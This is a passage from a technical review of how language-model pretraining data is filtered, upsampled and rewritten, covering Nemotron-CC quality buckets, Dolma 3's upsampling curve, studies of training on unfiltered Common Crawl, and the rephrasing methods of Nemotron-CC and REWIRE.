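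Su and colleagues don't give the weight of each group within a phase. If they sampled evenly from all the pages allowed into a phase, they trained the model on each page from the high group about twice on average and on each page from the medium group slightly more than once. In that case, the grade had a fairly small effect on how often they repeated the pages they used.

Neither phase included the medium-low and low groups, which together hold 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 30% of the original text in the dataset. The run therefore still had a threshold, at bucket 12, but it let through 70% of the text, whereas DCLM's lets through 10% of the pages. The low group did serve as raw material for rewriting.

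NVIDIA's later models follow the same pattern. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists medium, medium-high and high crawl text, plus rewritten high-quality text. *Nemotron 3 Nano* and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) add rewritten medium-high text, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists rewritten medium text. None of the four mentions a medium-low or low group. The 550-billion-parameter Ultra model trained on 20 trillion tokens, and crawl text made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion and 38% of the last 5 trillion. Even though it used more than 9 trillion tokens of crawl text, the run apparently left out the bottom two groups.

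Choosing the best text may matter more than saving it for the end of training. Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of 90% DCLM-RefinedWeb and 10% DCLM text, once shuffled together and once with the DCLM text at the end. The shuffled version scored 41.3 on CORE, and the ordered version scored 41.0. With 20% DCLM text, both versions scored 41.6. NVIDIA's second phase is much longer and also changes the text from outside the crawl, so it could still help for other reasons.

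Other developers who use NVIDIA's groups sometimes set a higher quality cutoff. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a mixture that repeats the highest-scoring and rewritten groups for several epochs and leaves out the large medium group. In *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), two models train for four epochs on a high-quality subset of about 570 billion unique tokens, which gives 2.3 trillion tokens in total, and a run of that length requires little other data. But the medium group is nearly half of the original Nemotron-CC, so datasets like these again leave out much of the text that NVIDIA's looser selection recovered.

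### Dolma 3's curve

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built Dolma 3 to train its Olmo 3 models. Dolma 3 uses a curve to turn a page's rank into a number of copies, rather than sorting pages under a few labels. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls this method quality-aware upsampling.

Ai2 applies the curve late in the process. It began with 252.6 billion documents, and its rules and English filter removed about 85% of them. Deduplication removed three quarters of the remainder, leaving 9.7 billion pages with 8.1 trillion tokens. Ai2 has no exemption like NVIDIA's, so it discards any page that breaks a rule, whatever its score.

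Ai2 deliberately deduplicates thoroughly, even though this removes the extra weight that good pages get from having many copies. It then repeats pages according to their classifier scores, so that the repeated pages are high-scoring ones.

Ai2 sorts the pages into 24 topics, such as politics, literature and games, and ranks them within each topic. Its classifier is similar in design to DCLM's, but its examples of good text also include chatbot conversations. Ai2 then splits each topic into 20 buckets of 5%, which makes 480 groups. A page about games is ranked only against other pages about games, which protects topics that the classifier would rank low as a whole.

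The protection is only partial, because Ai2 decides separately how much of each topic to use. It trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics, fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. The tests covered question answering, mathematics and code, and the chosen mixture contained far more science and software than the web does. Less favored topics can therefore shrink, although the best pages within each topic still come first.

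For each topic, let *x* be a page's rank by quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The number of copies is

f(x) = 0 if x < a

f(x) = C · (x − a)^p · e^(λ(x − a)) if x ≥ a

Ai2 sets *a* to 0.4, so the lowest-scoring 40% of every topic gets zero copies. A computer search finds values of *C*, *p* and λ for each topic that meet three conditions:

- The area under the curve must equal the tokens wanted from the topic divided by the tokens available.
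- The top bucket may get at most seven copies on average, a limit that Ai2 found by experiment.
- The curve must never fall as the score rises.

Each bucket then gets the average height of the curve over its range.

For example, suppose a topic should supply exactly as many tokens as it contains, so that the area is 1. One permitted curve has *p* = 2, λ = 0 and *C* ≈ 13.9. A flat threshold could supply the same amount by keeping the top half of the pages and using each twice.

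| Percentile within the topic | Copies, flat threshold | Copies, curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 0 | 0 |
| 40–45 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 45–50 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 50–55 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 65–70 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 75–80 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 4.6 |

The curve removes the abrupt cutoff. A page just below the 40th percentile gets zero copies and a page just above it gets almost zero, which is sensible because the two are nearly the same. But compared with the flat threshold, pages just above the median lose most of their weight to the top pages, and pages just below the median gain only a small chance of being used.

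The totals for the real dataset look similar. The final mixture takes 4.5 trillion tokens of web text from the pool of 8.1 trillion, so it uses each token 0.55 times on average. Yet it includes only 3.15 billion of the 9.67 billion pages, or 33%, although 60% score above the cut-off. Ai2 left out the other pages above the cut-off because it kept only a fraction of their bucket or wanted little text on their topic.

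### Whether the curve beats a flat threshold

Ai2 compared its curve with four flat thresholds by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. To imitate a run of 4.51 trillion tokens, it repeated the text in each small run as often as the longer run would have to. The scores are in bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers to test questions, so lower is better.

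| Web text used | Copies | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Curve | varies | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The curve does better than all four thresholds in every comparison, and by a surprising amount. The thresholds' results are fairly close together, even though one uses ten times as many pages as another. On code, the curve is 18% better than the best of them.

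The size of that gap is doubtful. In a second experiment, Ai2 tested the curve alone, the topic mixture alone and the two combined. The curve alone scored 1.022, 0.821 and 0.809, noticeably worse than in the first experiment, and *Olmo 3* doesn't explain the difference. These results still beat all four thresholds on all three sets of tests, but the lead on code is less than half what it was. The topic mixture alone did better than the curve on question answering and mathematics, but worse on code. Combining the two gave the best result on all three.

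Reflection ran a cleaner test for its Beam model. Like Ai2, it divided its English web text into 20 buckets. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the team kept the top nine and compared a curve modeled on Ai2's with an equal number of copies for all nine. Both versions contained the same pages, so any gain had to come from the grading. Training on equal copies took roughly 10% more compute to reach the same result, a modest difference but twice the 5% that Reflection treats as the limit of noise.

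Reflection's curve is much gentler than Ai2's. It gives the best pages about two copies, where Ai2 allows seven, and it drops the bottom 55% of the text. The choice of test may explain some of the difference. Reflection measured how well its models predict ordinary web text, which favors training on a wider range of text, while Ai2 measured how well its models answer questions. Compute also matters. In Reflection's smaller experiments, the best number of buckets to keep grew from three to six as the runs got larger.

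### Another copy of a good page, or a first copy of a weaker one

Fang and colleagues studied this choice page by page. Their better-known result, that ten passes over DCLM can beat one pass over the pool it came from, compares only two extremes. In a second set of experiments, they varied the number of copies of each page within DCLM and trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens of the resulting data.

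They tried three plans. The first takes the highest-scoring pages and repeats them as little as possible. The second takes fewer pages and makes more copies of each, with the same number for every page. The third grades the pages, giving the best ones the most copies and reducing the number linearly as the score falls. The maximum was four copies when text was plentiful and five when it was scarce.

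| Plan | CORE, plentiful | MMLU, plentiful | CORE, scarce | MMLU, scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pages, least repetition | 46.1 | 46.0 | 40.4 | 28.3 |
| Fewer pages, more copies of each | 44.6 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 29.4 |
| More copies for better pages | 46.0 | 44.2 | 41.2 | 30.4 |

In the plentiful case, they chose from all 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM, so one copy of each selected page was enough to fill the run. Unnecessary repetition lowered scores, especially on MMLU. In the scarce case, they chose from 280 billion tokens with so many duplicates that even the plan with the least repetition used each page about three times. Grading performed better in that case.

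However, the lead on CORE was only 0.8 points, less than scores can vary between runs on identical data, and the MMLU scores are not far above guessing. These results fit the idea that grading helps when good text is scarce, but they fit the idea that it makes no difference almost as well.

Fang and colleagues think that training on a high-scoring page many times is probably still better than training on a low-scoring one once. Their experiments can't settle this question, because every page had already passed DCLM's classifier, so even the lowest-scoring was in the top 10% of its pool. NVIDIA's bucket test included much lower-scoring pages, and its results give some reason to be more optimistic about pages in the middle of the range, at least the first time a model trains on them. Neither team compared the two options directly, for example by testing a fifth copy of a page from bucket 19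 against a first copy of one from bucket 12.

### Grading needs a better classifier

A threshold works if the classifier puts each page on the correct side of the line, but a curve also depends on how the classifier ranks pages far above it. An error near the top does more harm when the page appears seven times.

Existing classifiers may not be good enough to grade pages. Reflection had a strong language model compare about 100 pages in pairs to produce a reference ranking, and checked how well several classifiers reproduced it. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, DCLM's classifier scored 0.02, FineWeb-Edu's 0.37 and Reflection's own 0.88. The comparison favors Reflection's classifier because it was also trained on a language model's judgments of quality.

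The training results support the same conclusion, though. When both classifiers were used with the same kind of curve, training with DCLM's took about 35% more compute than training with Reflection's to reach the same result on general web text. The better ranking therefore gained more than three times as much as the curve did. Since Dolma 3's classifier is built much like DCLM's, Ai2 could plausibly gain more from changing the classifier than from refining the curve.

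An upsampling curve can also amplify a classifier's bias. If the classifier overrates pages that sound like a helpful answer, the training data may include those pages seven times. A poem that it ranks in the bottom 40% of literature pages is still excluded, as it would be under a threshold.

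## Training on Common Crawl with no filter

Even with graded pages, Ai2 and NVIDIA left the lowest-scoring text out of their training runs. Mohri and colleagues tried the simpler approach of keeping everything. They found that a large enough model, trained for long enough, does better on raw Common Crawl text than on any of five filtered versions.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) provides a precedent from image models. It trained models to match images with captions, using a web pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter keeps roughly the 10% of pairs whose captions fit best. When training used 128 million pairs in total, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tests by 7.5%. This advantage shrank with longer training, and beyond about 450 million pairs the unfiltered pool did better. By then, training had used each filtered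 pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for each pair in the unfiltered pool.

Goyal and colleagues also estimated how fast pairs of different rank lose value when repeated. By the fourth pass, training on the best tenth of the pool was worth less than a first pass over pairs ranked between the 20% and 30% marks. The bucket experiments on text did not settle this comparison. The numbers probably don't carry over to language models, because image-caption models learn by comparing each pair with many others, and developers often train them for 30 passes or more.

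### Six versions of one small sample

Mohri and colleagues ask which dataset gives the best model with unlimited compute. For each dataset, they look for the lowest loss they can reach with any model size and any length of training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text.

Training for many passes over 240 trillion tokens would take too much compute, so the researchers used a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool. They made five filtered versions of it, using the English rule alone, the repetition rule alone, the stop-word rule alone, the whole rule-based stage, and the full DCLM pipeline. The versions range from about 338 million tokens with the stop-word rule to 14 million with the full pipeline. Each filter keeps the same fraction of the sample as it does of the full crawl.

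They then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, for up to 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the unfiltered sample. Each point on their curves is a separate run, and they tuned the weight decay. They measured the average loss on three collections of English text: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a set of textbook-like texts that a language model wrote.

The unfiltered sample was the worst of the six with little compute but the best with the most compute. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on it than on any filtered version, and larger models did so earlier. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text reached the lowest loss, 3.37, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely tokens. The 15-million-parameter model still did worse on the unfiltered sample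 than on the four larger filtered versions after 100 billion tokens, and its curves showed no sign of crossing.

Scores on three question-answering tests moved in roughly the same direction, though with much more noise.

This doesn't mean that a raw page is as useful for training as a filtered one. The full rule-based stage leaves 87 million tokens, and a large model soon learns what it can from them. After that, more passes help little or even do harm, while the model can still learn more from the unfiltered sample. The team tried weight decay only between 0.1 and 0.5, and a wider search might have made more passes over the filtered versions useful.

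The full DCLM pipeline was at a particular disadvantage because it left only 14 million tokens, which is very little for a model of any size. Mohri and colleagues therefore tested it with 100 million filtered tokens, about as many as it would keep from a crawl sample seven times as large. With a large enough model and enough training, the results were still worse than those from the unfiltered sample and the looser filters.

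Oddly, the unfiltered sample also beat the English-only version, even though all the test text is English and most of the unfiltered tokens come from pages that the language filter rejects. Perhaps a large model learns things from Spanish or Russian pages that help it predict English, or the extra variety delays memorization. Either way, the English pages that the rules discard can't fully explain why the unfiltered sample beat the rule-filtered data.

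### Random strings and shuffled words

To see how bad text can get before it does harm, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the sample. For the first, they made up 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents. For the second, they took crawl pages from outside the sample and shuffled the words on each page. The most extreme version had eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

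Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model, but the damage shrank as models grew. With random strings, larger models came close to the loss they reached on the plain sample, and a small dose helped slightly. Shuffled pages were more useful. After about 11 billion training tokens, or 16 passes over the plain sample, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages than without them at every dose but the largest. At the largest dose, it still did worse than without them at 100 billion tokens, though it was still improving.

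Shuffling the words on a page doesn't change which words appear there, so a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" are related if both are on the page. The plain sample had no new pages after the first pass, so it is fair to conclude that a new page with its words shuffled can be more useful than repeating an old one.

Scrambled text is a poor choice when fresh text is plentiful. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* trained models on mixtures with different shares of scrambled documents, without repeating any text. A model trained on a cleaner mixture usually predicted a dirtier mixture better than a model trained on that dirtier mixture did. The exception was models trained only on unscrambled text.

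A model also has to recognize junk to ignore it. Mohri and colleagues checked this by measuring the loss at different positions in a document. Training on the shuffled pages improved predictions over the document as a whole, but not at the first token, where the model has no context from which to infer whether the page is scrambled. This hardly matters in practice, because people rarely use a model without context.

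### Why a larger model can tolerate junk

Mohri and colleagues suspect that a large network can process junk in components that don't interfere with the rest, while a small network has no spare components. They prove a version of this for a very simple network that multiplies its input by a matrix of rank *r*, where *r* is the number of independent patterns the matrix can hold.

The training data consist of several tasks, and junk is simply one more task. Each task has its own kind of input, so the network can always tell which task it faces. Together the tasks contain ρ patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵨ, where a pattern is stronger if it is more common or has more effect on the output. The lowest error the network can reach is

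lowest error = noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ᵨ

A network of rank *r* learns the *r* strongest patterns, and each pattern it doesn't learn adds the square of that pattern's strength to the error. Suppose the data contain a useful pattern of strength 2 and a junk pattern of strength 3. A network of rank 1 learns only the junk and has an error of 4 on the useful text, so filtering out the junk would help it. A network of rank 2 learns both patterns and gains nothing from the filter.

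The formula matches the experiments in that junk hurts small models but not large ones. It doesn't explain why shuffled pages help, because under the formula junk is harmless at best. It also assumes that data is unlimited and that the network can always recognize junk.

### From a small sample to the whole crawl

The full DCLM-Pool is about 360,000 times larger than the 670-million-token sample. To see how the result changes with size, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. This time they compared the raw text only with the rule-filtered version. They recorded how much training on the raw text it took to beat the best loss reached with the filtered text at any length of training.

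For a model with 1 billion parameters, the results were roughly as follows. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

| Unfiltered sample | Left after the rules | Passes needed | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670M | 87M | 1 | 0.7B | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2B | 260M | 3 | 6B | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10B | 1.3B | 10 | 100B | 6 × 10²⁰ |

The largest sample is 15 times the size of the smallest, but reaching the crossover took about 150 times as much training. With a larger filtered dataset, the model runs out of new text later, so a model trained on the raw crawl has to outperform a stronger baseline.

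Larger models needed fewer passes over the data before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. Smaller models sometimes never reached that crossover. A model with 80 million parameters reached it with the 670-million-token sample but showed no sign of reaching it with the 10-billion-token sample. After about 100 passes the loss can start to rise again, so a crossover that would come very late may not come at all.

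Extending this to the full 240 trillion tokens requires an assumption about how developers will train. The team tried two, 600 training tokens per parameter (the ratio of DeepSeek V4) and four passes over the crawl. Under each assumption, they estimated the sample size at which a run would just reach the crossover for each model size, then fitted a line relating sample size to compute on logarithmic scales. Both lines fit very well and put the crossover for the full crawl near 10³⁰ operations.

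The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the two assumptions describe very different runs. At 10³⁰ operations, a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for 42 passes over the crawl, while four passes imply about 174 trillion parameters. Each line is also based on at most five model sizes, and the team estimated some of the crossovers by extending curves from shorter runs. The largest sample they trained on was 24,000 times smaller than the crawl in the prediction. The true figure could easily be ten or a hundred times higher or lower.

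Even a hundredth of that figure would be beyond current training runs. Mohri and colleagues put the largest known runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 2,000 times too little, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer. It includes the training after pretraining, as backslashN (2026) notes in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*. The other Claude models may have taken more, and another commenter in the thread guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would still be nearly 700 times too little.

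The amount of compute at which the raw crawl overtakes the filtered dataset could change. Anthropic attributes its low compute figures to rapid progress in algorithms, and a more efficient recipe might lower the crossover point if it lets a training run learn as much as a larger one does today. Having a language model rewrite the filtered pages could raise it, because the developer gets more text to train on and the filtered dataset lasts longer. Mohri and colleagues add that rewritten text might be the better choice if junk helps mainly by making memorization harder, but they didn't train on any, so their results don't settle the question.

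The crossover comes at much less compute when there is little text. In the table, a 10-billion-token sample reached it at 6 × 10²⁰ operations, a tiny fraction of a 10²⁶-operation run. A team with a small crawl, such as one in a language with few web pages, might already do better with loose filters or none. This is a guess, because the samples mixed many languages and the tests were in English.

### Looser filters for larger models

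Filtering still improves models at ordinary compute budgets. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens clearly beat models trained on a random sample of the same three web datasets. A developer with more compute than that can loosen the filter gradually, rather than keep it strict or remove it entirely.

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) measured how far to loosen the filter. Their method, BETR, ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. A page scores highly if it is closer than nearly all other pages to at least one of more than 14,000 questions. The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, so the method doesn't use the test questions.

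They trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC, choosing the best balance of model size and training length for each compute budget. Keeping 3% worked best below about 10²¹ operations, and 10% around 10²². Their fitted curves predict that keeping 30% works best beyond 10²³, but the runs used for the fits only went up to about 6 × 10²¹.

None of these models ran out of text, so repetition can't explain the shift. Larger models apparently benefit more from varied text even when high-scoring text is plentiful. This reason to loosen filters is separate from the one Mohri and colleagues found.

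The best share to keep roughly follows this formula, where *C* is the number of operations:

share kept, in percent = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

Doubling the share takes 16 times as much compute. Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, within reach of today's training runs. But on DCLM-RefinedWeb the best share grew more slowly, in proportion to *C* to the power 0.14, and that formula reaches 100% only at about 10³⁰. The match with the figure from Mohri and colleagues is a coincidence, because the 100% here is a pool that has already passed the rules, not the raw crawl, and a slightly different exponent would change the answer by a factor of ten. The difference between the two pools is more informative. Both contain cleaned web text ranked by the same method, but they give answers more than 30,000 times apart.

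The shift is also slower when a developer trains a model of fixed size for longer, which is common because smaller models are cheaper to run. For a model with 6.6 billion parameters, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best share still moved from 3% to 10%, but it didn't reach 30% at any budget below 10²⁴ operations. Doubling the share would take about 200 times as many tokens. Extra size seems to matter more than extra training, which fits the finding that the 15-million-parameter model didn't benefit from junk however long it trained.

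Longer training does narrow the gap, though. Mizrahi and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models on all of DCLM-RefinedWeb and on the 10% that DCLM's classifier ranks highest:

| Training tokens | Ten tests, whole pool | Ten tests, top 10% | MMLU, whole pool | MMLU, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140B | 56.0 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.4T | 63.3 | 64.8 | 54.6 | 63.1 |

Training ten times as long cut the classifier's lead from 5 points to 1.5. The remaining lead came mostly from MMLU and the ARC science questions. On HellaSwag, TriviaQA and two other tests, the model trained on the whole pool scored the same or very slightly higher.

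### What a quality classifier selects

A quality classifier can therefore raise exam scores a lot while doing little for other tests. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* helps explain this. The researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections from a web dataset, using several sets of examples of good text to guide the selection. As the selection got stricter, accuracy on easy science questions generally rose. But for most sets, the loss on the examples themselves fell and then rose. With two of the sets, a model trained on a strict selection predicted the examples worse than a model trained on unselected text.

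The reason is that such a classifier favors pages unlike most of the crawl. A page's rank depends on how common pages like it are among the examples, divided by how common they are in the crawl. Suppose chatty answers make up 10% of the examples and 5% of the crawl, while formal explanations make up 1% of the examples and 0.1% of the crawl. The ratio is 2 for the chatty answers and 10 for the formal explanations, so the classifier ranks the explanations higher even though they are rarer among the examples. A style can therefore rank low just because it is common on the web.

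This preference often improves exam scores because much of what is common on the web is junk. In one experiment, the researchers treated the top 20% of the crawl as a new set of good examples, large enough to train on without repetition. A model trained on that set scored 50.1%. They then trained a new classifier on the set and used it to select the top 1% of the crawl. A model trained on that selection scored 53.8%.

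But the gains didn't spread to other text. With scrambled documents, training on cleaner text usually made a model better at dirtier text too. The same pattern didn't appear in pages ranked by a classifier. Training on high-scoring pages is therefore no general substitute for training on low-scoring ones if the model needs to predict low-scoring pages well.

### Dialect, informal writing and false statements

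This is a reason to expect an unfiltered dataset to help with dialects and informal registers, but Mohri and colleagues didn't test whether it does. All three of their test collections lean toward text that filters tend to keep. C4's text has passed the obscenity rule and other filters, FineWeb-Edu's pages all have high educational scores, and Cosmopedia imitates textbooks.

Training on the raw crawl worked best even for predicting the kind of text that filters select, which makes the main result more impressive in one way. But a model could reach a low loss on all three collections and still be bad at predicting song lyrics, forum slang or African American Language. An unfiltered dataset at least keeps these in their original wording and at the share they have in the crawl, though it also contains far more junk than a filtered dataset would.

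False statements are more dangerous than gibberish. A model can learn to treat random strings separately because they look different from other text, but a page that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France looks like any other page about capitals. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough such pages would teach a model of any size the wrong answer.

They argue that the crawl contains few of them. For questions from four MMLU subjects, they searched crawl pages for matching keywords and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The ratio was similar in college biology and medical genetics, and they found no contradictions in world religions. Most matching pages neither supported nor contradicted the answer.

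The check is small and covers favorable subjects. The team chose subjects with very rare keywords, and people who write about medical genetics usually know something about it. Pages about vaccines, diets or elections could easily have a worse ratio.

Standard filters might not help much with such pages. The paper's second theoretical result is that a filter improves a model's answer to a question only if it keeps a larger share of the pages with the right answer than of the pages with the wrong one. Rules about punctuation and word length have little to do with truth, and a classifier that rewards clear explanations may also give false ones a high score if they are clearly written.

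## Nemotron-CC and REWIRE: prompting a model to rewrite low-scoring pages

Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text helps only with large models and long training runs. A language model can instead rewrite low-scoring text before training. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tested rewriting on ordinary web pages, and NVIDIA then used the method on the lowest-scoring pages in Nemotron-CC. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented REWIRE, a method from Meta and two universities in which a much larger model may expand and reorganize a page as well as rephrase it.

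### Rewriting web pages in set styles

Maini and colleagues wanted more text in the styles that seemed most useful for training. Earlier work suggested that Wikipedia-like text deserves extra weight, and the web has little text in question-and-answer form, which is how people use chatbots. They prompted Mistral-7B, a fairly small chat model, to paraphrase passages from C4 in four styles: simple enough for a toddler, similar to Wikipedia, terse and difficult, and question-and-answer. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model often lost information when paraphrasing longer ones.

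They then mixed the rewrites with the same amount of original text. Rewrites are clean, and a model that has only seen clean text may struggle with users' typos.

The main test used models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The model trained on half of C4 (85 billion tokens) plus question-and-answer rewrites of it averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding, compared with 47.4% for half of C4 alone and 47.3% for all of C4. Doubling the original text didn't help, so the rewrites must have added something other than quantity. Random changes to the wording don't seem to be enough either, since deleting words or swapping in synonyms worked much less well than rewriting in a smaller experiment.

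The style of the rewrites affected the scores. In shorter runs that used 35 billion tokens of C4, the mixture with question-and-answer rewrites averaged 48.4% on the same tests, compared with 46.7% for the mixture with Wikipedia-style rewrites. The question-and-answer style has an advantage because the tests consist largely of questions. But NVIDIA chose the Wikipedia style for low-scoring pages.

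Maini and colleagues rewrote pages from C4 without sorting them by quality. Those pages had already passed C4's filtering rules, and they weren't trying to recover discarded text.

### How Nemotron-CC rewrites its lowest-scoring pages

The low group in Nemotron-CC consists of pages that all three of its classifiers rank in the bottom 35%. Su and colleagues found that these pages tend to contain more noise and errors, which they hoped rewriting would remove while keeping the useful information.

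Nemotron-CC used Mistral NeMo, a chat model with 12 billion parameters, to paraphrase each page in segments of one or more complete lines. Each segment had to fit within 512 tokens, including the prompt, because the model oversimplified longer inputs. Nemotron-CC discarded any single line that was too long. The prompt was a short instruction to paraphrase the text in "high quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia".

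The team removed unfinished answers, formatting marks and openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:" from the output. They dropped any result shorter than 50 tokens, then rejoined the remaining passages from each page.

Rewriting reduced the text from 403 billion tokens to 336 billion, a loss of 17%. Some of the loss is presumably noise and wordiness that the model removed, but the length limits also discard text regardless of its quality. They exclude a long forum post without line breaks because it is too long, and a short comment whose paraphrase comes to 30 words because it is too short.

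To test the rewrites, the team trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. The datasets differed only in whether the low-scoring pages were original or rewritten.

| Test | Original pages | Rewritten pages |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.9 | 41.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 67.7 | 71.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 41.8 | 45.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.0 | 42.8 |
| HellaSwag | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| MMLU | 48.2 | 47.1 |
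| Reported average | 52.5 | 54.0 |

The reported averages evidently leave out Winogrande, one of the ten tests. With Winogrande included, the average rises from 53.9 to 55.3, which is nearly the same gain. Most of the gain comes from science and common-sense questions.

Su and colleagues suggest that the drops on some tests may come from misinformation that the rewriting introduced. The 1.1-point drop on MMLU could also be noise, since they report only one run for each dataset. They didn't check whether the rewrites were accurate or faithful to the original pages, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

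The comparison also lacks a third model, trained on neither the low-scoring pages nor their rewrites. It shows that rewriting these pages is better than training on them as they are, but a developer would usually leave them out. Another of the team's mixtures, with eight copies of the high-scoring pages and less low- and medium-scoring text, averaged 55.8 on the same measure. This is higher than the average for the mixture with rewrites, although the two mixtures also differ in other ways.

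NVIDIA has since concentrated on better pages. Even in the original dataset, it generated 1.5 trillion tokens from high-scoring pages, over four times as many as from low-scoring ones. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes rewriting medium-high pages as well, which yielded another 2.1 trillion tokens, and says that NVIDIA had previously rewritten only high-scoring pages. So NVIDIA seems to have stopped rewriting low-scoring pages in later versions of the dataset.

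### REWIRE: treating each page as a first draft

Nguyen and colleagues thought that many low-scoring pages have useful content but are too incoherent or thin to teach a model much. A paraphrase doesn't fix that, so they let the rewriting model fill gaps and develop the page's points, which they call guided rewriting. This requires a more capable model, so they chose Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

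The prompt presents the page as a draft that an AI assistant wrote for some task. The model must identify the task, take the role of an expert, write out its reasoning and make a plan. It then writes an improved version, drawing on the draft where useful. The instructions ask for better formatting, deeper reasoning and no digressions, and they forbid shortening the text. The team keeps only the improved version.

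The prompt treats each page as an assistant's attempt at a task, which most web pages are not. It therefore pushes pages such as diary entries and jokes toward the form of an answer, even though they weren't written to solve anything.

The last step is to select the best rewrites. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new classifier with the same examples of good text as DCLM's classifier, but with random rewrites as the negative examples. They kept the top 10% of rewrites by the new classifier's score and mixed them with the top 10% of original pages by the DCLM classifier's score.

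### Results at three sizes

The experiments simulate a shortage of web text. For each model size, the team took a fixed random sample of 72, 140 or 345 billion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb. Training on only the top 10% of each sample required four passes over the data. Adding an equal amount of rewritten text reduced this to two passes.

| Training text | CORE, 1B | CORE, 3B | CORE, 7B | MMLU, 7B |
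|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, top 10% | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 | 32.6 |
| Originals, top 20% | 28.2 | 36.3 | – | – |
| Rewrites only, top 10% | 27.0 | 31.7 | – | – |
| Originals and rewrites, equal parts | 29.9 | 36.4 | 44.5 | 44.7 |
| Originals and rewrites, 60:40 | – | 37.5 | – | – |
| Originals, top 10% of a doubled pool | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 | 35.6 |

Adding rewrites raised CORE at every size, but the two smaller gains are weak evidence. At 1 billion parameters, the 1.0-point gain is smaller than the spread that *Beyond a Single Extractor* found among models trained on identical data. At 3 billion parameters, the equal mixture gained only 0.2 points, and the 1.3-point gain that Nguyen and colleagues emphasize came after they changed the ratio to 60:40.

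The gain of 2.5 points at 7 billion parameters is more convincing. MMLU also rose by 12 points at that size, but scores can differ by nearly that much between similar runs of this length. In a run twice as long, the rewrites added 7.3 points on MMLU and 2.3 on CORE. A longer run at 1 billion parameters also gained 2.4 points on CORE, so the benefit doesn't require a large model.

The doubled pool shows what the developer could have gained by finding twice as much web text. The mixture with rewrites outperformed the doubled pool at 1 and 7 billion parameters, but at 3 billion it did so only with the 60:40 ratio. In the longer 7-billion-parameter run, its lead shrank from 2.0 points to 0.5. The rewrites seem to have helped about as much as doubling the pool.

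Stronger weight decay might have narrowed the gap. The team used DCLM's standard setting for every dataset, but Fang and colleagues found that a stronger one recovers much of what a model loses through repetition. The model that repeats its data four times would probably benefit more than the one that repeats it twice.

Rewritten text alone did worse than original text, by 1.9 points at 1 billion parameters and 4.5 at 3 billion. Maini and colleagues had already found that models trained only on rewrites were much worse at predicting several kinds of ordinary text, such as books and philosophy papers. They attribute this to rewrites lacking the special characters, tags and styles found in original text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kang and colleagues of more than a thousand models, in which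 the best mixtures contained around 30% rewrites.

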